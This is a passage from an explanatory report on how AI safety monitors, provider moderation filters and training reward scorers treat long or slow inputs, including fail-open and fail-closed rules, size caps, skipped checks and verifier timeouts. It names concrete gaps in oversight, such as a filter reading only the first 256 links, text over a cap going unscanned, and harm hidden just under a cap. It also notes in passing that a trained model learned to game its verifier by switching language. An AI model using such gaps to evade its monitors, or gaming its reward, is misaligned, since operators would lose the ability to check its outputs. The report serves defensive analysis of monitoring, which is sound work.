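| Truncation | 390 go through; the monitor flags 210 | All go through |
| Handover | Wait for a second check | Wait for a second check |
| Later checking | All go through; the monitor flags 420 afterwards | All go through |

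Failing open adds no delay or refusals, but it reduces detection where harm is most common. The catch rate is 95 percent in the easy band and 28 percent in the hard band.

Failing closed stops all 600 harmful requests but refuses 19 legitimate ones for each harmful one. The refusals are as uneven as the missing checks were, because the system refuses 60 percent of legitimate hard requests for lack of time but only 0.1 percent of easy ones. If harm is mostly in short inputs, as in the reversed example, the system refuses about 2,000 legitimate hard requests for each harmful one.

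Uber's cap is a real-world example of failing closed on long inputs. In a sample of 23,738 production prompts, 85.7 percent had fewer than 1,000 tokens and about 500 exceeded the cap.

A designer who chooses to fail closed must also decide what counts as an unfinished check. *PolicyGuard* blocks a prompt after a timeout, a network failure or an unreadable answer from the classifier. This matters for long inputs because, in four of the monitor versions that Chen and colleagues tested, between 6.5 and 39.7 percent of answers at the greatest length were not usable verdicts. A system that treated an unreadable answer as permission would fail open in those cases, even though the monitor had responded.

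Blocking all of a robot's actions can be dangerous. *AuthGuard-R* (2026) describes a design that rejects ordinary actions when the check fails but still allows a short list of emergency actions, including stopping, releasing a dangerous grip, returning to a marked safe position and asking a person for help. The design also requires that the language model's unchecked command never reach the motors when the checking program crashes.

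Truncation catches some of the harm that failing open would let through, but the log may show 100 percent coverage of the hard band when the monitor has read only 40 percent of hard requests in full. How much harm the monitor misses depends on which part it reads. In a test of six monitors, Chen and colleagues found that showing only the harmful passage raised the detection rate from 47.8 to 70.2 percent, while showing the same amount of harmless filler instead lowered it to 24 percent. A monitor that always reads the first few thousand tokens may therefore do well or badly on a long input, depending on where the harmful part is.

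Handover passes the work to another person or system. If a person needs two minutes per case, the 12,000 hard requests in every million take 400 hours to review. Security teams already have this problem with alerts. According to field studies cited by Koutidis and colleagues, the main cost is analysts' time rather than detection, because most alerts are false alarms. If reviewers fall behind, the operator again has to decide what happens to the cases they don't reach.

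A monitor can send fewer cases for review as it improves. In a small demonstration with 15 invented patient messages, Malomgré and Simoens's system initially sent 9 for review because it was too uncertain to decide, not because it ran out of time. After two updates to its rules, it decided all 15, allowing 9 and blocking 6. The test reused the same messages after each update, so it gives little indication of how many new cases would need review.

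Later checking gives the monitor as much time as it needs, but the harm happens before the check. With a detection rate of 70 percent, the monitor eventually flags 420 of the 600 harmful requests. Whether this helps depends on what the operator can still undo. In the robot tests in *RESCUE*, every monitor usually raised its alarm too late for the robot to recover, among attempts where both the alarm time and the last recoverable moment were known. That moment often came early in the attempt, so the monitors were not necessarily slow.

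Waiting can also make a check more accurate. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) compared monitors that judged a model's reasoning step by step with monitors that read the whole reasoning and its conclusion. The miss rate was 42 percent for the first group and 38 percent for the second. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of seeing the conclusion, so it suggests that live checking is harder but is weaker evidence of how much harder. An operator who checks earlier to prevent harm may have to accept more misses.

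### Choosing by risk

The rule that Malomgré and Simoens proposed in March 2026 combines several of these responses. After a timeout, the system blocks high-risk actions, including physical actions with a large impact, and creates a priority case for review. Lower-risk actions may go ahead if the system logs them for later review. If timeouts persist, a *circuit breaker* switches the whole system to reduced operation so a slow monitor doesn't cause failures elsewhere.

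Suppose that 2,000 of the 12,000 unfinished hard requests involve high-risk actions, and that these include 400 of the 600 harmful ones. Under the rule, the system blocks two-thirds of the harmful requests and refuses 1,600 legitimate ones instead of 11,400. The other 10,000 requests go through, 200 of them harmful, but each leaves a record that the check didn't finish. Reviewers must still handle those records, so the rule reduces the work of handover only if they can deal with low-risk cases quickly or check a sample.

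The benefit in this example assumes that harm is concentrated in high-risk actions. If the 600 harmful requests were spread evenly over all 12,000, blocking the 2,000 high-risk requests would stop only 100 harmful ones. The rule could still be worthwhile, because an irreversible action may do more damage than a reversible one. Malomgré and Simoens demonstrated other parts of their system but did not test the timeout rule, and they list latency and the cost of human review as future work.

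The system must also determine the risk level before the check finishes. For an agent, the type of action may be enough, since a bank transfer carries more risk than a calendar lookup. A chat message has no action type, and its risk may depend on text the monitor has not yet processed.

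## Moderation filters: what happens to long or slow requests

Companies that sell access to AI models usually offer moderation filters that screen users' messages and the model's replies. They often publish exact size limits for these filters but rarely state how long a check may take. They differ in what they do with text the filter hasn't checked, and in whether developers can find out in time to act that it wasn't checked.

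### Azure lets a reply through when its check is late

Microsoft's cloud service, Azure, filters prompts and replies with classifiers for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm. If the filter is down or can't finish in time, the request "still completes without content filtering", according to the April 2026 version of Microsoft's *Content filtering overview*. Microsoft had published the same rule by November 2025.

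An unfiltered reply looks almost the same to the developer's software as one that passed the filter. It arrives with the status code for success and an ordinary reason for ending, such as having reached its maximum length. The only documented sign is an error in the content_filter_results field, with the message "The contents are not filtered". Microsoft advises developers to check for this error. Software that checks only the reason for ending, where Azure reports blocked replies, would miss it. In the 2025 version, Microsoft spelled the field name without the final "s", so software written from that version might check for the wrong name.

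Because the error comes with the reply, a developer can still make the application fail closed. If the reply arrives all at once, the application can check for the error before showing anything and, if it finds one, discard the reply or send it to another filter. People using an application built on Azure are therefore protected from unfiltered replies only if its developer has added this step.

Microsoft doesn't state how long the filter may take, how often it runs out of time, or whether this happens more with long replies. Timeouts would be more common with long replies if Azure's filter, like most monitors, needs more time to read more text. But if outages cause most of the unfiltered replies, length would make little difference to whether a reply is filtered, because an outage affects short and long requests alike. Microsoft also monitors Azure separately for misuse, which might reveal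 some of the harmful requests later.

According to Microsoft, when the filter blocks a reply that the application requested in one piece, the user normally receives none of it, but in rare cases Azure may return part of a longer reply.

### Azure's asynchronous filter

Many chatbots show a reply while the model is still writing it. By default, Azure holds back each portion until the filter has checked it, so the reply appears in bursts. Microsoft's *Content streaming*, also from April 2026, says that text in this mode is fully vetted before users see it, but doesn't repeat the exception for checks that don't finish in time.

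Developers can choose an Asynchronous Filter instead. Azure then sends the text immediately and checks it in parallel. If the filter finds a violation, Azure stops the reply, and Microsoft guarantees a violation signal within about 1,000 characters of the offending text. Microsoft recommends this mode where low latency is critical and the application can remove text it has already shown, as in internal development tools. For customer-facing chatbots in regulated industries, it recommends the default mode.

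Here the provider openly trades safety for speed, but a short harmful reply is more likely than a long one to reach the user in full. If a harmful reply is 600 characters long, the user may see all of it before the signal arrives. If the harm begins at character 500 of a 6,000-character reply, Azure should stop by about character 1,500, which is 1,000 characters (about 170 English words) later, and the user never sees the remaining three-quarters. In Microsoft's example, a user asks for the lyrics of "Hey Jude", and the signal that stops the reply covers 991 characters.

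While the reply streams, Azure also reports how many characters the filter has fully checked, so developers can see how much of it the filter has covered. Few size caps or deadlines come with such a precise record of coverage.

In November 2023, Microsoft (2023) limited the asynchronous filter to approved customers with certain uses, such as summarising text or writing code. By April 2026, any customer could switch it on. AI SDK's *Azure OpenAI Slow to Stream*, a help page for a programming toolkit, lists switching it on among the remedies users have reported for slow, uneven streaming.

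### Model Armor's size caps

Google Cloud has published size caps for its filter service, Model Armor, since shortly after the service launched in February 2025. Model Armor screens for content such as harmful text, malicious links, sensitive data and *prompt injection* (text that tries to override a model's instructions). The table shows how its treatment of long text has changed. The word counts assume Google's figure of four characters per token and six characters per English word, including the space.

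| Date | Cap on the prompt-injection filter | Result for longer text with no match |
|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | 2,000 tokens (about 1,300 words) | No error |
| July 2025 | 10,000 tokens (about 6,700 words) | "Skip detection" |
| Early August 2026 | 10,000 tokens (about 6,700 words) | "Execution skipped" |
| November 2026 | 65,536 tokens (about 44,000 words) | "Execution skipped", with the reason |

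In June 2025, Google Cloud told customers that for text over a filter's token cap "the accuracy of the detection is reduced, but no error is returned", so developers couldn't tell from the result alone whether the filter had examined the whole text. They could compare the text's token count with the cap, but Google had published conflicting figures. According to Google Cloud's *Model Armor release notes*, every filter had a cap of 2,000 tokens from 28 May 2025. The June document gave caps of 10,000 tokens for harmful content and 130,000 for sensitive data.

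The release notes also record a change in July 2025, after which most filters reported a match if they found one in an over-long text and returned "skip detection" if they didn't. The sensitive-data filter returned "skip detection" for any text over its cap. By August 2026, Google Cloud had made the rule the same for all filters. The label "skip detection" is slightly misleading, because a filter that can report a match in an over-long text must have scanned at least part of it.

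On 25 August 2026, Google raised the cap for most filters to 65,536 tokens, 33 times the limit on prompt-injection checks in June 2025, so far fewer prompts will now exceed it. It is less certain that the filters will catch more of the harm in long prompts. The monitors that Chen and colleagues tested missed far more harmful inputs when the text was very long. If Model Armor's filters do the same, a harmful 50,000-token prompt that used to return "skipped" may now return "no match". Instead of a warning that the prompt had not been checked, the developer would get a result that is probably wrong. Google's documentation of the limits doesn't give detection rates by length.

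Google Cloud says its quotas and limits are meant to allocate resources fairly, prevent overload and help customers manage their use. Google doesn't attribute these token caps to latency. The caps don't apply in real-time streaming mode, where Model Armor checks each piece of text as it arrives.

The software company Arthur also raised the cap for the toxicity classifier in its Shield product, from 1,200 to 8,000 tokens, according to the release note *July 16, 2025* (Tatsumi, 2025). Customers who ran Shield on their own machines had to change the setting themselves, so some may still have had a cap of 1,200 after the update.

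### Limits on links, files and languages

Some of Model Armor's other limits don't depend on the number of tokens. As of November 2026, it truncates the list of web links it checks to the first 256 in a prompt or reply, so someone could put 256 harmless links in front of a malicious one. Google describes a "skipped" result for text over a token cap but none for extra links. Model Armor also skips any file or image larger than 4 megabytes.

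The sensitive-data filter has a limit of half a megabyte, which Google says is about 130,000 tokens of English. Computers store an English letter in one byte and a Russian letter in two, so a Russian text reaches the limit after roughly half as many letters. A byte limit can so leave more text unchecked in some languages than in others.

Until February 2026, Model Armor also skipped a request if the developer had stated the prompt's language and the automatic language detector disagreed. Prompts that mixed languages or imitated another language were presumably the most likely to cause a disagreement. Google has since changed Model Armor to use the language the developer states. The old rule is one of the few documented cases of a filter leaving text unchecked because it was unusual, regardless of length or time.

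Developers also affect what a filter can check by choosing which text to send it. Google Cloud's *Sanitize prompts and responses* (May 2026) tells developers to submit only the user's latest message, not the earlier conversation. This keeps the text short, but if a user spreads a harmful request over several harmless-looking messages, the filter never receives them together. Every message could then count as fully checked even though the filter never examined the whole request.

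### What an application does with "skipped"

"Skipped" is more informative than "no match", but it protects users only if the application acts on it. Model Armor called directly returns a report and leaves the application to decide whether to continue. The report contains several fields, which Google Cloud's *SanitizationResult* defined as follows in September 2026:

- The overall match field has two possible values, "match found" and "no match found".
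- A separate field shows whether all, some or none of the filters ran successfully.
- Each filter has its own fields, which show whether it ran and whether it found a match.

The overall match field has no value for "unknown". If a long prompt causes some filters to be skipped and the rest find nothing, the overall result is presumably "no match found", which Google says means the "input passed all filters". Only the other fields show that some filters didn't finish.

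Suppose 20 of every 1,000 prompts are over the cap, and 5 of those 20 are harmful in a part the filters don't scan. An application that checks only the overall match field lets all 20 through, as it would have before Google introduced "skipped". One that blocks every skipped prompt stops the 5 harmful ones but also the 15 legitimate ones. An application could also split long prompts and submit the pieces separately. Model Armor returns the same report in all three cases, and the outcome depends on the developer's code.

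Promptfoo, which makes software for testing AI systems, advises developers to treat skipped and failed checks as "indeterminate rather than clean". Promptfoo's *Testing Google Cloud Model Armor* also recommends counting them separately from clean results. Otherwise, a test of the filter could record an attack that the filter never read as one it had judged safe.

Letting "skipped" prompts through became riskier in September 2026, when Google introduced a trial version of *exclusion rules*. These let developers list words or patterns that the filters should ignore because they cause false alarms. Model Armor applies the rules only to the first half-megabyte of a text. If a filter finds a match in a longer text and the rules don't excuse it within that portion, the filter returns "skipped" because it can't confirm how the rules apply to the full text. An application that allows skipped prompts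 would then admit a text in which the filter had found a match.

Some developers connect to Model Armor through LiteLLM, a gateway that passes requests between applications and AI models. By default, LiteLLM blocks a request if Model Armor returns an error or if an attached file exceeds 4 megabytes. In the documentation's example, the user receives a message that a 5-megabyte attachment was too large to scan. LiteLLM also blocks attachments that consist only of a link or a file reference, because it has no content to send to Model Armor. This can obstruct ordinary work, since the documentation describes such references as the recommended way to attach files on Google's platform. LiteLLM therefore offers a setting that lets these attachments through unscanned while still blocking requests when Model Armor returns an error.

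### When Google's platform can't reach Model Armor

Google also builds Model Armor into its own service for running Gemini models, formerly Vertex AI and now the Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform. The October 2026 version of Google Cloud's *Integrate Model Armor with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform* lists three situations in which the platform skips the check and continues with the request: Model Armor isn't available in the region, is temporarily unreachable, or has an internal error. Google warns that these situations can "occasionally expose unscreened prompts or responses".

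The platform doesn't fail open in every case. If it sends a request to a region where the developer's filter settings don't exist, the request fails. In the mode that blocks violations, the platform also reports errors caused by missing permissions or exhausted quotas. By default, a project can make 1,200 Model Armor calls a minute, so a burst of traffic that exceeded this limit should at least produce a visible error.

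None of the three situations involves a size cap, and Google gives no time limit for the check. A connection that times out might count as "temporarily unreachable", but Google doesn't define the term. It also doesn't explain what the platform does when Model Armor is working normally and returns "skipped" because the prompt is too long. For long inputs, how the platform handles skipped prompts matters more than the rule for outages, because it would affect every prompt over the cap.

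The integration also can't screen prompts or replies that contain documents, such as PDF files. Google tells developers to screen these by calling Model Armor directly. This gap probably affects long inputs more than short ones, because people often supply long material as an attached document. Some of the longest inputs may therefore go unscreened unless the developer has added that call.

A developer using the built-in integration also has less information than one using Azure. According to Promptfoo, replies from Google's platform don't include detailed results for each filter, so a normal reply doesn't prove that screening took place. Developers have to switch on logging to see the results, and they may not read a log entry until after the user has seen the text. Azure returns its error with the reply, so the application can still withhold the text. Developers who want to fail closed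 on Google's platform can call Model Armor themselves and wait for its report.

### Uber's Persona Guardrail

Pal and colleagues at Uber explain in their October 2026 paper that their 4,096-token size cap limits both the memory each request needs and the longest time a check can take. They also publish traffic and speed measurements, which the Microsoft and Google documents don't contain.

The guardrail gives each assistant a written list of what users may ask it to do. A language model drafts the list from the assistant's code, tools and instructions. The guardrail then runs alongside live traffic without blocking anything, and engineers add legitimate requests the draft missed. In tests, a generic description of the assistant led the classifier to approve 25 percent of messages it should have blocked. A revised list of permitted requests reduced that to 4.7 percent, while the share of legitimate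 messages wrongly blocked stayed at about 3.6 percent. With only a list of forbidden requests, the classifier approved 49 percent of the messages it should have blocked.

The latency target also determined which model checks requests. The engineers compared five models on requests to one assistant. The table gives each model's median time per check and the share of each kind of request it approved. A good monitor approves nearly all the legitimate requests and few of the others.

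| Model | Median time (ms) | Legitimate | Off-topic | Attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 81 | 49–67% | 5% | 11% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B (chosen) | 95 | 99–100% | 5% | 15% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 150 | 96–99% | 1% | 7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 168 | 77–84% | 0.5% | 12% |
| Qwen3-8B | 170 | 85–93% | 0% | 7% |

The chosen model approved 15 percent of the attacks, about twice as many as Qwen3-VL-30B did. Pal and colleagues rejected Qwen3-VL-30B because its median latency of 150 milliseconds exceeded their target of 100, though it also blocked slightly more legitimate requests. The time limit therefore reduced detection for inputs of every length even though every check finished, a loss that coverage figures don't measure. The researchers didn't report results by difficulty, so it is unclear whether the slower model's advantage was greatest on hard attacks.

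In the engineers' load tests, the chosen model met its 90th-percentile latency target. Its 99th-percentile latency was 77 milliseconds at 5 requests per second and rose above 100 milliseconds at 30 requests per second.

Pal and colleagues describe no cut-off at the 100-millisecond target. If there had been one, Uber would have lost about one check in a hundred at 30 requests a second, and slightly more at 50. The load test shows how close the slowest checks come to the target, but it isn't evidence that any requests went unchecked. The results also aren't broken down by message length, so they don't show whether the slowest checks were on long messages or on messages that arrived at a busy moment.

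### The prompts over Uber's cap

The classifier never sees the 2.1 percent of production prompts that exceed the size cap, because the system rejects them first. A rejection presumably stops the request, since the assistant starts only after the guardrail approves. But Pal and colleagues don't describe what the application does next. It might show an error, ask the user to shorten the message or pass the request to a person.

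The 2.1 percent depends on more than the length of users' messages, because the cap applies to everything the classifier reads, and most of that is shared instructions and policy. If these take up 3,000 tokens, about 1,100 remain for the message, or roughly 700 English words. An assistant with a longer list of permitted requests leaves its users less room. The guardrail also checks the assistant's replies, so some of the rejected prompts may have contained long replies rather than long requests.

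The published error rates probably leave out prompts over the cap. Pal and colleagues report that the guardrail wrongly blocks fewer than 1 percent of legitimate messages in production. If more than half of the prompts over the cap were legitimate, the cap alone would push the rate above 1 percent. Uber's monitoring counts rejections for length, but as an operational measure alongside processor use and availability, so the accuracy figures alone would not show the legitimate users whom the cap turned away.

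Uber's tests also don't show how well the guardrail works on long messages that fit under the cap, because all the test messages were short. The guardrail blocked 97 percent of plain attacks, 94 percent of off-topic requests, and 92 percent of the longest type, which combined a legitimate request with an attack or an off-topic request. Moderate differences in length therefore seem to matter little. In another experiment, AI models tried to get past the guardrail, some with access to its exact list of permitted requests. It blocked more than 85 percent of the attacks from the most capable model. Pal and colleagues don't report whether any of these attacks used very long messages.

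An attacker gains nothing by exceeding the cap, but might hide a harmful request in a message just under it. Chen and colleagues' results suggest that detection could be weaker at that length. The 2.1 percent and the test results don't measure how often this would work at Uber.

Of these providers, only Uber reports what share of its traffic exceeds a size cap. Microsoft doesn't report how often its checks are late, and Google doesn't report how often its checks are skipped. Uber doesn't estimate how many of the roughly 500 rejected prompts were harmful, so its figure shows that a production filter leaves some long inputs unread, but not that those inputs are more likely to be harmful than others.

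## Reward scoring in training: what happens to long or slow answers

Developers also score answers automatically during training. In *reinforcement learning*, the model answers practice questions, a program gives each answer a score called a reward, and the training software adjusts the model to make high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. If an answer gets no score, nothing unsafe reaches a user, but the training either leaves that answer out or adjusts the model in the wrong direction.

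Rewards come from two main sources. A *reward model* is a language model that predicts which answers people would prefer, and developers use it for qualities with no answer key, such as helpfulness and safety. A *verifier* checks whether an answer is correct by comparing the result of a maths problem with the known solution, or by running a program the model wrote against a set of tests.

### Why a training step waits for its slowest answer

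In each training step, the model writes several answers to every question in a batch, the reward program scores them, and the software updates the model. Many developers wait until the last answer is finished before updating the model, so that every answer comes from its current version.

In *RollPacker*, Gao, Zhao and colleagues (2025) timed training steps for a 14-billion-parameter model. Three-quarters of its answers were shorter than about 1,100 tokens, but the longest ran to the limit of 16,000. Generating the answers took 66 to 72 percent of each step, and scoring them took 5 to 13 percent. Processors that had finished their short answers stood idle until the longest one ended. The pressure to cut answers short therefore comes from the cost of idle hardware, since no user is waiting for a reply.

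A long or slow answer can lose its score if the model hits a length limit before reaching a result, the verifier times out, the system drops the slowest answers so that the update can start, or the reward model doesn't process the whole text. The effect on training depends on whether the system then scores the answer as zero, leaves it out of the update, penalizes it for length or finishes it later.

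### A group of eight answers

Many current systems compare each answer with the other answers to the same question. They compute an *advantage*:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose the model writes eight answers. Four are correct and earn 1 point each, and four are wrong and earn 0. The scores have a mean and standard deviation of 0.5, so each correct answer has an advantage of +1 and each wrong one has an advantage of −1.

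Now suppose that two of the four correct answers time out. The table shows the advantages under each treatment.

| Treatment of the two slow answers | Fast correct | Slow correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full score | +1.00 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| Scored as zero | +1.73 | −0.58 | −0.58 |
| Left out | +1.41 | none | −0.71 |
| A quarter of a point deducted | +1.26 | +0.70 | −0.98 |

If timeouts score zero, training discourages the two slow correct answers as much as the wrong ones. If the system leaves out the slow answers, the model isn't trained on them. The third row assumes the system removes them before computing the mean. If it removes them afterwards, the other six answers keep the advantages in the second row. Finishing the slow answers later restores their full score, but the model has changed by then.

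A timeout removes more of the training signal when the question is harder. If only one of the eight answers is correct and it gets a full score, its advantage is +2.65. If that answer times out and scores zero, all eight rewards are the same, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

This happens often when limits are tight. *DLER* (2025) trained a model to give shorter answers. Early in training, around half of the questions earned zero for all 16 answers, mainly because every answer was too long. *DLER* concludes that this biases learning towards easier questions, which the model can already solve within the limit.

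### Answers that reach the length limit

An answer cut off at a length limit usually has no final result, so a verifier marks it wrong. In the *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025), a limit of about 8,000 tokens cut off roughly 40 percent of answers at the start of training. The report notes that such an answer typically scores zero even if the complete answer would have been correct.

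Length limits affect hard maths problems most. *Learn to Reason Efficiently with Adaptive Length-based Reward Shaping* (2025) found that more than 75 percent of a small model's answers to problems from AIME, a difficult American competition, exceeded 8,192 tokens, compared with 15 percent on MATH500, an easier set. The same pattern lowers harm-weighted coverage in monitoring, where harmful inputs take the place of hard problems.

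*DAPO* (2025), from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, tested two remedies. One, *overlong filtering*, leaves cut-off answers out of the training update. The researchers trained a 32-billion-parameter model on 17,000 maths problems and tested it on AIME 2024, averaging over 32 attempts at each problem. Filtering raised its accuracy from 30 to 36 percent.

The other remedy is a soft length penalty. DAPO gives a correct answer +1 and a wrong one −1. It deducts nothing up to 16,384 tokens, then steadily more until the deduction reaches a full point at 20,480, where generation stops. A correct answer of 18,432 tokens therefore scores 0.5, losing a quarter of the two-point gap between correct and wrong answers, as in the last row of the table. Adding the penalty raised accuracy from 38 to 41 percent, but training already included filtering and one other improvement, so the result doesn't show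 what the penalty would achieve alone.

Filtering seems to help most when the limit is tight. *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on maths in four stages, with limits of 8,000, 16,000, 24,000 and 32,000 tokens, and at each stage compared filtering out answers that were too long with giving them a negative reward. At 8,000 tokens, where about 30 percent of answers were too long at first, filtering clearly helped. The benefit shrank at 16,000 and almost vanished at 24,000. At 32,000 the model did better without filtering, scoring 71.4 percent against 70.2 on AIME 2024 and 48.0 against 45.1 on a programming test.

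Models also adapt to a length limit. In *PAEC* (2026), a limit of 3,072 tokens cut off about a tenth of answers at first and fewer as training went on. The paper describes this as a possible "implicit selection pressure" against very long answers. That pressure could teach the model to reach a result quickly or to drop reasoning that hard problems need.

The 8,000-token stage of *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* gives evidence of both. The average answer shrank from over 5,000 tokens to about 4,000, and accuracy on AIME 2025 fell from 48.4 to 44.6 percent. But when the researchers raised the limit to 16,000, accuracy rose to 56.7 percent, compared with 51.8 percent for a model that had skipped the 8,000-token stage. At least in this case, a tight limit early in training did no lasting damage and probably helped.

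### Padding and loops

The main argument for penalising long answers is that they are often bad. In *rStar2-Agent* (2025), filtering out over-limit answers brought no benefit and increased their share. Many of these answers repeated themselves, and without a negative reward, nothing in training discouraged the repetition. The researchers went back to penalising over-limit answers. The Skywork team also found that penalising cut-off answers saved tokens and preserved the model's ability to improve when the limit was later raised.

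The same problem occurred in other experiments. *MR. Judge* (2025) trained a model to judge answers about images, and the model mostly failed by looping or reasoning without end. Training barely improved it until the researchers gave zero reward to anything over 1,024 tokens. When *Surrogate Signals from Format and Length* (2025) rewarded longer answers, 52.9 percent of answers exceeded the maximum length by step 54.

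Padding can grow even when training doesn't reward length. *Mitigating the Length-Scaling Tax with Online Distillation* (2026) analysed 5,824 answers to 26 easy questions and found that the answers became longer during training, with more repeated word pairs and more words that signal second thoughts. A reward for correctness alone can't reverse this, because when every answer in a group is correct, each has an advantage of zero.

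Neither filtering nor the soft penalty is a reliable remedy. *VL Norm* (2025) tested both on a number puzzle with a 3-billion-parameter model, and neither improved results. Filtering produced the longest answers, and the soft penalty produced the shortest.

*Part I: Tricks or Traps?* (2025) offers an explanation for some of the disagreement. With a limit of 8,000 tokens, many of the answers cut off were long but coherent reasoning. With a limit of 20,000, more of them were repetitive or failed to stop. Raising the limit therefore shifts the cutoffs from answers to hard problems toward rambling ones, which fits the *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* results.

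Length alone doesn't show whether an answer is long because the question is hard or because the reasoning is bad. *DARTS* (2026) found that the longest answer to a question can be more than ten times as long as the average answer to that question. Difficulty can't explain this gap, because the question is the same. *An Empirical Study on Eliciting and Improving R1-like Reasoning Models* (2025) found that correct answers were on average much shorter than incorrect ones, but it still left cut-off answers out of training because an incomplete answer doesn't prove that the reasoning was bad.

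The most direct test would be to let the model finish a random sample of cut-off answers under a much higher limit, then score them. If many are correct, and most of those answer questions the model rarely solves even when allowed many tokens, the original limit is removing correct answers to hard questions. If the answers run for another 20,000 tokens without reaching a result, the limit is mostly removing rambling. The researchers would need to measure each question's difficulty separately, for example by the share of complete answers that are correct.

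Repetition is an easier sign to check. *Part I: Tricks or Traps?* searches backwards from the point where an answer stopped and counts the answer as a loop if it contains enough repeated text. But some answers in that study had already given the right result and then carried on aimlessly, so they were not wrong and the inputs were not hard. And when *rStar2-Agent* used repeated phrases to detect bad answers during training, the model's reasoning scores fell, possibly because it also repeats itself when it usefully checks its work.

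*Anti-Length Shift* (2026) instead lowers an answer's score for length only if all the answers in the group for that question are correct and this one is extremely long compared with the rest. Hard questions rarely get all correct answers, so their long answers usually keep their scores.

### When the verifier runs out of time

Checking a program means running it, and some programs run for a long time or never stop. In one of Gao and colleagues' training runs, with a limit of 30 seconds per test, about 5 percent of prompts hit the limit and scored zero. Waiting for them raised scoring's share of total training time to nearly 22 percent.

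The 5 percent figure doesn't show how many of those programs would have passed with more time. A timeout is also sometimes the right verdict, since programming contests count a program that is too slow as wrong. A timeout is a missing score only if the program was good enough and the limit was too tight, or if the machine caused the delay.

Giving harder problems more time can protect slow but correct programs. *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* (2026) allows three times as long as a reference solution takes, with a minimum of 10 seconds and a maximum of 30. If the reference takes 6 seconds, the model's program gets 18.

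RollPacker limits how long a program can run on each test to 1.5 times the longest run of any correct program the model has written for that test so far, with a minimum of 2 seconds and a maximum of 30. This saves time on programs that will never finish, but it can also keep rejecting correct programs that are slow. If the slowest correct program so far took 4 seconds, the limit is 6. A correct program that needs 8 seconds scores zero, and because it is stopped before it finishes, it can't raise the limit for later programs.

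Very short time limits also make the score depend on the machine. *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (2026) ran the same programs in two test environments. With a 10-second limit, the results nearly matched because almost all correct programs had time to finish. With limits under a second, the results diverged, and at 0.1 seconds one environment recorded many more completed programs than the other.

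Timeouts can also come from a problem with the test machines rather than a slow program. The *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) traced some timeouts to nearly full disks on the machines that ran the tests. After the developers fixed this, fewer than 1 percent of attempts were invalid because of timeouts. Such a fault, like an outage of a moderation filter, doesn't necessarily affect hard answers more than easy ones.

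*Code-A1* (2026) tries to keep such faults out of the update. If the test server fails, the system retries up to five times, waiting a minute between attempts. Answers that still get no response earn zero. The paper says this causes no update because the whole group has the same reward, but that is true only if every answer in the group earns zero. If two get no response and others pass, the two get a negative advantage, as in the group of eight.

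A verifier can also misjudge answers to hard problems even when it finishes in time. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of verifier errors. One verifier wrongly rejected 49.0 percent of correct answers to the hardest quarter of problems but only 0.6 percent of those to the easiest quarter. This is an extreme case, because the verifier had no answer key and its developers measured it outside training. As with monitors on long inputs, extra time alone may not prevent these errors.

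Wrongful rejections usually do less damage than wrongful acceptances. In a coding experiment in the survey, a model trained with accurate scores reached 20.8 percent. At the same overall level of scoring error, it reached 16.0 percent when most errors were wrongful rejections and 14.6 percent when most were wrongful acceptances. But the experimenters added those errors at random, whereas timeouts depend on an answer's length or speed, and a model can learn to avoid what is consistently rejected. Gupta and Joshi describe a model that learned to answer in Chinese because its verifier rejected English. A model whose slow answers always score zero could similarly learn to avoid slow methods, including correct ones.

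### Dropping slow answers or finishing them later

Some systems start more answers than they need and stop once enough have finished. RollPacker starts 25 percent more questions, and 25 percent more answers to each, than a training step needs. In most steps it keeps the first 128 questions to finish, with the first eight answers to each. Slow questions go into a queue, and when the queue is full, it runs them together in a step that waits for every answer.

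Gao and colleagues' conclusion that only the order of training changes is true of the questions, since none are lost this way, but not quite true of the answers. In an ordinary step, the system starts ten answers to a question and keeps the first eight to finish, so the two slowest never receive a score. If those two would have been correct, the model misses two examples of careful work on a question it otherwise answers quickly.

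Training was 2.03 to 2.56 times as fast as with a standard system, and average accuracy on a mix of maths, programming and general questions was nearly the same. Accuracy on the hardest questions could still have fallen without changing the average much.

*TAILROLL* (2026) stops the slowest answers only when their group already has enough finished ones. This did not reduce the reward in its two main tasks, but a more aggressive setting did. That drop is consistent with the system discarding long answers that were still useful for training, but the researchers did not isolate the cause.

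*APRIL* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that saves unfinished answers so the model can continue them in the next step. It starts 512 answers and stops when 256 are complete. In maths tests with two models, it produced 22.5 percent more tokens per second on average. Final accuracy was 2.1 percentage points higher on average, but individual results ranged from 1.6 points lower to 12.8 higher.

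The drawback is that several versions of the model may each write part of a long answer. About 40 percent of the tokens in a typical step came from answers that an earlier version had begun. Training remained stable, and no answer needed more than five versions to finish. Zhou and colleagues warn that relying on much older versions might do harm.

### Safety rewards and long inputs

There is much less evidence about safety rewards. *DAPO* and *APRIL* trained on maths alone, and most of the 46 training studies in a survey by Gupta and Joshi used mathematical tasks. Gupta and Joshi found no training studies of verifiers for agents, whose sessions can be very long.

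The same arithmetic applies to a safety reward. Suppose seven of eight answers are acceptable and one long answer is harmful. With full scoring, the harmful answer has an advantage of −2.65, so training strongly discourages it. If the system leaves it out because it is too long, the seven remaining answers all have the same reward and the model learns nothing about the harm. Scoring every over-long answer as zero would discourage the harmful one, but it would discourage a harmless long answer just as strongly, so the model would learn to avoid long answers whether or not they are harmful.

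For reward models, the best evidence concerns accuracy on long inputs. *LongRM* (Tang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) introduces a test in which a model reads a long context, such as a document, and chooses the better of two responses. The contexts run up to about 128,000 tokens, and guessing would be right half the time. The table compares accuracy on the test's safety questions with accuracy on the safety part of RewardBench, an established test with short inputs.

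| Model | Short inputs (%) | Long inputs (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 84.7 | 73.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 82.8 | 66.4 |
| Skywork-Critic 8B | 91.1 | 60.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 89.6 | 37.9 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 86.4 | 22.9 |

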